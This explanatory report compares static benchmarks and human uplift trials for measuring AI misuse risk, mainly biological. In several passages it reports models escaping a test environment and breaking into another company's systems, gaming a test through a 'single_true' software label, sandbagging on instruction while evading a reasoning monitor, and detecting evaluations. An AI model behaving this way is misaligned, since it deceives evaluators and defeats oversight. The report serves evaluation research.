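# Static benchmarks and human uplift studies: which evaluation methods suit which AI risks

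## What benchmarks and uplift studies measure

AI companies and government institutes test whether new AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network or manipulate other people, and whether the models could do damage by themselves. Two methods supply much of the evidence. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Software gives the questions to the model and marks its responses. A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not. Uplift is the change in human performance that the access causes.

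A benchmark measures what a model can do, while an uplift study measures what a person can do with the model that they could not do without it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful in its explainer on AI safety evaluations.

A model's benchmark score and its measured effect on people's performance can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly on a written exam for washing-machine technicians. In an uplift study, 200 people with no training each get a broken machine and an afternoon to fix it. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use the internet and the model. If 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second succeed, the model has helped, but much less than its exam score would suggest. If 10 people in each group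 succeed, the study shows no uplift, perhaps because participants described the fault too poorly to get useful advice, made mistakes in a repair that the model had explained correctly, or found the same information in a free video. Conversely, a model with a mediocre exam score might help a great deal if it is good at suggesting what to check next, a skill the exam didn't test.

### The methods, and how red-teaming differs

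Most benchmarks resemble school exams. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key. Where a question has many acceptable answers, a second language model often marks the response using a rubric. These tests need no human users, so evaluators can easily repeat them on every new release. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, warns that automatic marking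 pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, which may not be what they wanted to know.

An agentic evaluation is also automated, but the model gets tools and a task with many steps. For example, evaluators might give it a command line and a practice computer network, and record how far it breaks in. This is closer to real action than an exam is, but it still involves no human user.

A human uplift study measures people as well as the AI system, by comparing participants who use the system with a control group who work without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for a third condition in which the system attempts the same task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether participants and the system reached a solution together or the participants merely passed on one that the system had produced by itself.

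Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI institute ties it to help for bad actors, and that OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Uplift can also be zero or negative. Some studies find that AI access does not improve performance, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, call the term a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

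In expert red-teaming, a separate practice, specialists try to get harmful output from a model or get around its safeguards. They improvise instead of using a benchmark's fixed questions, and they have no control group. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it or could have found it with a search engine. Red-teaming is good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at measuring how much they matter. A study's label doesn't always match its design, however. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, calls its 527 teams of participants "red teams", but it is an uplift study because its purpose was to measure what a model adds to internet access.

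### Whose ability, compared with what

Before evaluators can test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, they need a threat model, which specifies who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline document, gives three illustrative profiles of non-state actors for chemical and biological risks: a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with a doctorate or equivalent experience, and an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities. The choice of profile determines whom a study should recruit and what task it should set. Many studies recruit novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field, though the exact definition varies between studies.

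*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor needs money, skill, equipment and materials, and may already have some of these. AI can supply some of what is missing. The same model could therefore give a trained group with a laboratory the last thing it needs and still leave an amateur far from able to cause the harm. A state programme may have had everything it needed before the model existed. Most serious harms also take a chain of tasks, and as NIST stresses, a model may help with only some of them.

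Measured uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the actor. In the washing machine example, 2% of untrained people might succeed with no help, 10% with the internet, 17% with the internet and last year's model, and 20% with the internet and the new model. The uplift from the internet and the new model together would then be 18 percentage points over no help, 10 over the internet alone, and 3 over the internet with the older model. All three figures are correct, and a headline could report any of them.

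Comparing people who use a model with people who have no outside resources credits the model with everything the internet already offered. Internet search is a more natural baseline for misuse, because the usual policy concern is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existed before. A comparison with an older model suits a company deciding whether a new release increases risk. But if companies repeat this comparison with every release, a series of 3-point increases can add up even though each one looks harmless. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. The internet baseline also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so an "internet only" control group may be getting AI help anyway.

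### Three ways to state one result

Success is a yes-or-no outcome, which 10% of participants achieve without the model and 20% achieve with it. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of medical trials, describes the common measures for such outcomes. The word "risk" in their names means probability, whether the event is welcome or not.

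- The risk difference is one rate minus the other: 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other: 20% / 10% = 2.
- The odds ratio uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 with the model and 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 without it, and 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25.

If the model made no difference, the risk difference would be 0 and both ratios would be 1.

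Studies of AI uplift report different measures, and readers who compare the bare numbers will go wrong. Here are three invented trials:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 | 4.13 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.4 | 2.33 |

Each measure ranks the trials differently. The trial in the top row has the largest effect by either ratio but the smallest by risk difference. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem for medical treatments.

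Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of success rates. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had "4.7 times the odds" of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group's success rate at about 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, it would put the AI group's rate at about 82%, or 1.6 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare in both groups.

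Vaccaro and colleagues propose the risk ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift because it has no units and is easy to understand. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, however, the calculation divides by zero. They treat the resulting infinity as a sign that the model has given people a wholly new ability. That conclusion seems premature in a small trial, because a control arm of 20 people would still record no successes about 12% of the time if the true success rate without AI were 10%.

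Knowing both underlying rates helps in judging danger. Among 1,000 attempts, a rise from 1% to 4% means 30 more successes, and a rise from 50% to 70% means 200 more. Whether 30 more successes are tolerable depends on what people were attempting.

### What a result can establish

A test is valid to the extent that it supports the claim someone wants to base on it. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The technicians' exam, for example, may test memory for part numbers more than skill at repair. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, models and settings, such as whether a finding about students in an afternoon session also holds for a determined group with a year to spend. Predictive validity is whether a test score predicts a later or more realistic outcome, such as whether technicians with higher exam marks fix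 more washing machines.

A well-run test does not necessarily measure what it is meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53% of the benchmark papers included evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Uplift trials have a similar problem. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a safer task and argue that it resembles the dangerous one. If the task is badly chosen, even a randomised trial can show convincingly that AI raised a score that has little to do with the danger.

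Showing that a danger exists and ruling it out also take different kinds of evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set lower bounds on what a model can do, not upper bounds. A model that completes a task has the ability, but a model that fails may still have an ability that the evaluators didn't draw out. Trying to draw out a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and it can change a result greatly. On one set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

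According to NIST, however, a model's failure on a task much easier than the harmful one is some evidence that it lacks the harmful ability. For example, a model that cannot find a security flaw in a few lines of code will probably not find one in a large program. Ruling out the ability this way is sound when the harmful task is harder than the test by more than better elicitation could make up. The jump from 5% to 71% suggests leaving a wide margin.

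Easy benchmarks have been useful for ruling dangers out, but only until they are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the benchmark to separate them or rule anything out. A high score at that point does not prove that the danger is real. NIST cautions that cheap early tests may point to a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm. Proof of danger has to come from a test closer to the harmful act, such as a study in which novices complete a difficult procedure with AI and fail without it.

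A trial that finds no uplift may have had too few participants to detect a real effect. It also tests only the route to harm that its designers chose, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that a lack of uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

### The human as user, as target, or absent

In the washing-machine trial, a person wants something and a model may help them get it. Weapons and cyberattacks fit that pattern. A person uses the AI and the harm falls on third parties, so uplift in the user's performance is the natural thing to measure.

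When the risk is persuasion or emotional harm, the person talking to the AI is the target. The AI may mislead them or make them dependent, and a score for how well they perform a task would not measure that. Researchers can still randomly assign people to talk to an AI or not, and then measure changes in their beliefs, behaviour or state of mind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines such trials broadly enough to cover effects on behaviour and wellbeing as well as performance. Some risks involve both a user and a target. When a propagandist generates messages with AI, the propagandist is the user and the readers are the targets, so researchers have to decide which of them to put in the experiment.

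Some risks don't require a human who wants the harm or knows how to cause it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Barnett and Thiergart consider such risks harder to assess than misuse. For misuse, evaluators need to match what human attackers could get out of a model. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had elicited, or deliberately perform badly in a test, and its inclinations matter as well as its skills. Uplift studies can't measure any of this, because they compare people with and without access to a model.

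## Static benchmarks of dangerous knowledge

Static benchmarks for biological risk consist of written questions about the knowledge a weapons project would need, but they leave out the most hazardous information. One widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025.

### Building the Virology Capabilities Test

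Experiments with viruses often fail for reasons that textbooks don't cover. A researcher whose cells have died will typically show pictures of them to a few colleagues, one of whom may have seen the problem before. Much of what those colleagues know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. SecureBio wanted to find out whether a model could give the same help, so each VCT question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

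SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team made the test. The 68 virologists who contributed had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. They wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and the team removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The questions cover methods that could serve both ordinary research and misuse. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous.

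To learn what a good score would be, SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who each answered only questions in the areas they had named as their specialties. They had internet access, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions.

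Scores have kept rising. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model that followed in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports its result from September 2026.

| Test-taker | VCT score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% (average) | – |
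| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | not reported |

SecureBio measured all of these scores, and the last was the highest it had seen. OpenAI's own run of GPT-6 Astra gave 55.8%. Models already outscore every individual expert, so the remaining human comparison is with groups. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

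### Why guessing earns almost nothing

The VCT is much harder to guess on than an ordinary multiple-choice test with four options, where a person who knows nothing scores about 25%. Each VCT question comes with four to ten statements, any number of which may be true, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one.

Suppose a question has *n* statements and the test-taker judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the question right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has *p* = 0.5, which gives these chances:

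- 4 statements: 0.5⁴ = 6.3%
- 6 statements: 0.5⁶ = 1.6%
- 10 statements: 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1%

The same formula shows why the experts' 22% is better than it looks. If every question had six statements, an expert who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, because 0.78⁶ = 0.225. A score of 57.8% would correspond to judging 91% of statements correctly. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and the statements within a question are probably not independent, but they suggest that all-or-nothing marking turns a moderate difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores. A mostly right answer from a model may still help a user, or its one error may ruin the user's work, and the VCT score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

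The experts' low average also raises a question about what the answer key measures. According to SecureBio, each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts matched that consensus less often than expected. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they draw on the views of many specialists in their training data. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from predicting what a panel of virologists would agree on, which is close to, but not the same as, knowing what would work in the laboratory.

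### WMDP, LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

The benchmarks that developers relied on before the VCT were easier, and models soon scored highly on them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. They suspect its makers cared less about practical laboratory skill than about "unlearning", the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that researchers have nonetheless widely adopted the biology part as a stand-in for a model's ability to help with misuse. By the time the VCT came out, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

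A multiple-choice score can also overstate knowledge, because a model may pick the right option from the way the options are worded. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, takes steps to stop models from using such shortcuts on WMDP's biology questions.

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in July 2024, covers a wider range of skills that a biology research assistant would need, such as interpreting figures, handling genetic sequences and planning procedures. It was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. In its ProtocolQA section, the model receives a published laboratory procedure with inserted errors and a description of the bad result they would cause, and must say how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and they point out that a malicious person could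 look up the correct published version.

ProtocolQA also shows that removing the answer options can make a test much harder for models. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that, within about two months of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the multiple-choice version, close to the roughly 79% scored by experts with internet access. OpenAI then rewrote 108 of the questions to require short answers and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. A scientist at the 80th percentile of that group scored 54%, while GPT-6 Astra, a leading 2026 model far stronger than o1-preview, scored 41%.

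In 2025, RAND compared frontier models on many tests of biological and chemical knowledge. According to *BioTIER*'s summary, the leading models had substantial expertise that could serve harmful as well as beneficial ends, and they outperformed experts on various biology benchmarks. A single flawed answer key is less likely to explain a result that holds across many tests, but these tests all measured only what models know.

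### The argument for ruling danger out

For some years, developers' main use for these benchmarks was reassurance. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that AI companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing models. If a model can't pass a biology quiz, the thinking went, it can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

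1. A person cannot cause the harm without certain knowledge.
2. The benchmark covers that knowledge.
3. The evaluators drew out the model's best performance.
4. The model failed the benchmark.

If all four are true, the model cannot supply what the person is missing. Each of them can be false, though.

An amateur would probably need a model's help with troubleshooting. A trained virologist already has that skill and might want other help, such as ideas for an experiment or faster data analysis. A model's failing VCT score would therefore be somewhat reassuring about misuse by amateurs, but it would give almost no reassurance about misuse by trained virologists.

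SecureBio deliberately left the most hazardous virology out of the VCT, and has partly filled the gaps with three other tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods, and World-Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A model that failed all four tests would be more reassuring than one that failed the VCT alone. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents a developer's scores for its own model, describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse project from start to finish.

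Barnett and Thiergart think the elicitation premise can't be established, because no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. They add that a model can learn from material a user puts into the conversation, so it might acquire in use a piece of a dangerous skill that it lacked during the test. The premise is easier to defend for misuse by people, because evaluators need only do better than the attackers would, and they may have advantages such as access to versions of the model without safety training. It is fairly plausible if the attacker is a lone amateur, but much less so if the attacker is a state with its own AI specialists.

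Evaluators choose what score counts as failing. OpenAI's warning level on the VCT is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. AI Frontiers objects that such thresholds are so high that real virologists, who have more than enough skill to cause serious harm, could count as no cause for concern. The objection is a good one, because the average virologist in SecureBio's study scored 22% and would be a very useful adviser to a novice who could consult them at any hour. If the aim is to rule out help for novices, the warning level should be well below the expert average. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert and would already have exceeded that level.

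By OpenAI's standard, too, the argument no longer works for recent models. They have passed the test, so the fourth premise is false.

### What a high score leaves open

If the argument for safety fails, the model isn't necessarily dangerous. The argument's first premise was that the harm requires the knowledge, which doesn't mean that anyone who can get the knowledge can cause the harm. To show danger, evaluators would also have to show that a novice can get the right advice out of the model, recognise it as right, carry it out by hand, and obtain the equipment and materials.

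An AI Frontiers article argues for a more alarming reading of the VCT, which it treats as a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology. It argues that the risk of a deliberate release depends on how many people have both the skill and the intent. So far, a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skill, so the risk would rise by orders of magnitude if AI gave it to hundreds of millions of people. This calculation assumes that users gain the skill that the model has, but a test without users can't show that they do.

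A related objection is that a person needs considerable expertise just to ask a question as detailed as those in the VCT. SecureBio agrees in part but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to have such questions. That is plausible for a patient beginner. But beginners must also notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately, and in the VCT an expert has already done both. Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, about half what the best models score alone.

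Developers have mostly responded to high scores by taking precautions before the danger was proven. Ho and Berg report that Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. OpenAI likewise treats GPT-6 Astra as having "High" biological capability, which means it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, though OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

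The old argument is still used at a higher level of capability. OpenAI has a further category, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the warning levels on four tests of predicting the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, and OpenAI concluded that the model is not Critical. On one of these tests, about how small changes affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a warning level of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that such levels are difficult to set, and for three of the tests it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also says that one test, on viruses that infect bacteria, is not directly relevant to the threat. The coverage premise is therefore weaker here than it was for the VCT, whose questions at least came from people's work with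 the relevant methods.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes help with known weapons from help with new ones. It judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached the higher level, which covers new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Leaked answers and saturation

A model can do well on a benchmark because it has seen the answers. Public questions like WMDP's, and discussions of them, may end up in training data. The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an agentic evaluation in which a model has to exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. But when OpenAI built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's training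 data ended, GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so memory does not fully explain its performance.

Answers can also leak through the test software. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from a set of five, without being told how many there were. Every set contained exactly one. Some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from a label in the software containing the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts of the model's work. Nobody would have found it from the scores, which were close to zero. OpenAI is retiring the test.

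Developers can reduce leakage by keeping questions private. OpenAI has never published its set of 60 questions on tacit knowledge, which it made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Another set has 156 questions about procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. But keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

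Saturation affects private tests as well. OpenAI believes that both of these sets may be saturated or close to it, and is considering retiring them. On the VCT, models are far from a perfect score, at 58%, and the test still separates better models from worse ones. But models have already outscored the experts, so the test can no longer rule out dangerous knowledge. A perfect score may not even be possible if some of the answers in the key are wrong.

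A statistical method called item response theory explains how a question stops being informative. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. Take a = 1 and two models with abilities of 4 and 5. On an easy question with b = 0, their chances of success are 98.2% and 99.3%, and evaluators would need a great many such questions to tell the models apart. On a hard question with b = 4.5, the chances are 38% and 62%.

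Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks for RAND. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about frontier models, but some hard ones still do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. An average over the whole benchmark can hide these gains because it includes easy questions that every model gets right.

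### Weak elicitation, refusals and deliberate underperformance

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test looks like ignorance unless evaluators account for it. On OpenAI's 60-question test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score was 90%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive answers. Leaving those 16 out, as SecureBio does in its reports, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the warning level.

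Leaving refusals out of the score can also distort it. Claude Opus 4 got one of the best scores on SecureBio's pathogen test but refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been unusually easy. A cleaner solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. SecureBio had access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hazardous requests.

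Evaluators can also give a model too few resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, examines an automated test in which Anthropic's model had to design genetic sequences. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of a million tokens (the units of text that models process), which would cost a customer about $50. The commentary estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and recommends showing how the score changes as the token allowance grows. It still agrees with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach the higher danger level.

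A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system checked the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

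This experiment is evidence that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when instructed to, but it does not show that the model does so unprompted. The score also fell only to 68.9%, which is still above the 60% that AI Frontiers gives for human experts on WMDP, although OpenAI may have used a different mix of questions. A model would have to score much lower than that to look harmless.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the outputs of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, mentioned a possible test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Detection alone matters less for a knowledge benchmark. A list of virology questions is obviously a test, and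 a model that recognises it as one will get the same score unless it also has an incentive to withhold correct answers. Sandbagging and weak elicitation can only make scores too low, so they undermine claims of safety but don't cast doubt on high scores. Leaked answers can make scores too high, which makes high scores less reliable.

### Epoch AI's critique and the case for benchmarks

Ho and Berg looked at the biological risk tests of eight AI developers in June 2025. Static benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks were saturated, with the VCT as the main exception. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making viruses. But they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any static benchmark, since these almost never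 capture the complications of real work.

Ho and Berg were at least as critical of the tests that developers kept secret. Descriptions were often so thin that readers could not tell what a test measured. In one Anthropic uplift trial, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant added risk was five times that score, or 125%. Anthropic's published account did not specify whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of a test might help someone with bad intentions, but Ho and Berg argue that this can't explain the omission of harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Developers also have a reason to test lightly or report little, because a worrying result could oblige them to add costly safeguards. At the time, Ho and Berg could find nothing published by four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral,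 Alibaba and DeepSeek) about testing for biological risk.

Ho and Berg also discuss two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the danger. One is that some manual skills come only from practice. The other is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Written tests barely cover manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, because virologists do not rank it far above other obstacles. They take no firm side on laboratories, but note that people more worried about the danger could reply that quite a lot of people already have access to one. They conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the possibility was real enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

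The same critics also defend benchmarks as the only tests whose results are easy to compare across companies and over time, and say that readers can usually look at sample questions to see what a score means. Benchmarks are also cheap and fast. In eight days of access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks, repeating the VCT at least ten times, as well as two agentic evaluations and about 22 hours of expert conversation with the models. No laboratory trial with human participants could be run that quickly. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, uses the VCT because the major AI companies share it through an industry body, which brings it closer to a common standard than competing benchmarks.

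Outside testing also eases some of the worry about secrecy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the VCT with refusals marked as wrong and 63.1% with refusals marked as correct, so the model refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding the refused questions, its score would have been about 60%, reasonably close to the 57.8% that SecureBio found when it excluded refusals from its test of a pre-release version. Such checks depend on the developer's cooperation. The commentary on Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to assess that model's chemical and biological risks before release.

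Scores on the same test aren't always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places its model among the highest performers on the VCT, but the developer used only the text questions from a version with 279 questions instead of 322, so the score can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's. Open-ended questions would avoid the shortcuts of multiple choice, but their results are harder to compare because somebody has to judge the answers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried having software grade a model's step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

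## How a human uplift trial is designed, and what weakens it

In an uplift study, researchers usually choose at random which participants may use the AI. Participants differ in skill, patience and prior knowledge, and random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly across the two groups. If the group with AI then does much better, AI access is the likely reason.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in mid-2025, who described what tends to go wrong in uplift studies. They discussed 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials and six were on biology. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so problems specific to company trials may be missing. Paskov and colleagues rated nine problems by how far the nature of language models causes them, and gave the top rating only to models changing mid-study. Four others, including control groups' easy access to AI, are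 familiar from older fields, but the usual remedies are no longer enough.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows in unusual detail how researchers handle these problems. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, with or without AI.

### Attackers and their stand-ins

What counts as success depends on the threat model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and gives two examples. For an unskilled loner who wants to cause a public disturbance, success might mean finishing a procedure with poor supplies. An attacker with specific targets might need a certain quantity of a product, so researchers would measure how much of a harmless substitute each participant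 makes. AI might greatly help participants finish the procedure but barely increase the quantity they produce.

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit stand-ins, usually students. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Their background in biology could bias the estimate either way, because they may have known enough to find answers online without AI, or enough to make better use of AI than a complete outsider would.

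Volunteers may also lack an attacker's determination. Paying them for success would help, but Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment can attract people who approach the experiment differently. It also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, because organised groups can pool skills and act on information that someone working alone could not use, and even a small gain for a state could matter a great deal. But testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps overall, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

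### What the control group may use

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. Because they couldn't ask other people for help, only the AI group could ask questions and get replies. This may have made AI look more useful than it would be to an attacker who can ask strangers for advice.

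Researchers can also shrink the measured effect by giving both groups too much information. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that it probably reduced the uplift it could observe in one task by giving every novice the published paper on which the task was based. Finding that paper might have been one of the main things AI could help with.

Keeping AI away from the control group is harder than keeping an experimental drug away from patients, as one of the experts told Paskov and colleagues. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 12%, and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 8. The trial would need about two-thirds more participants to detect this smaller difference as reliably.

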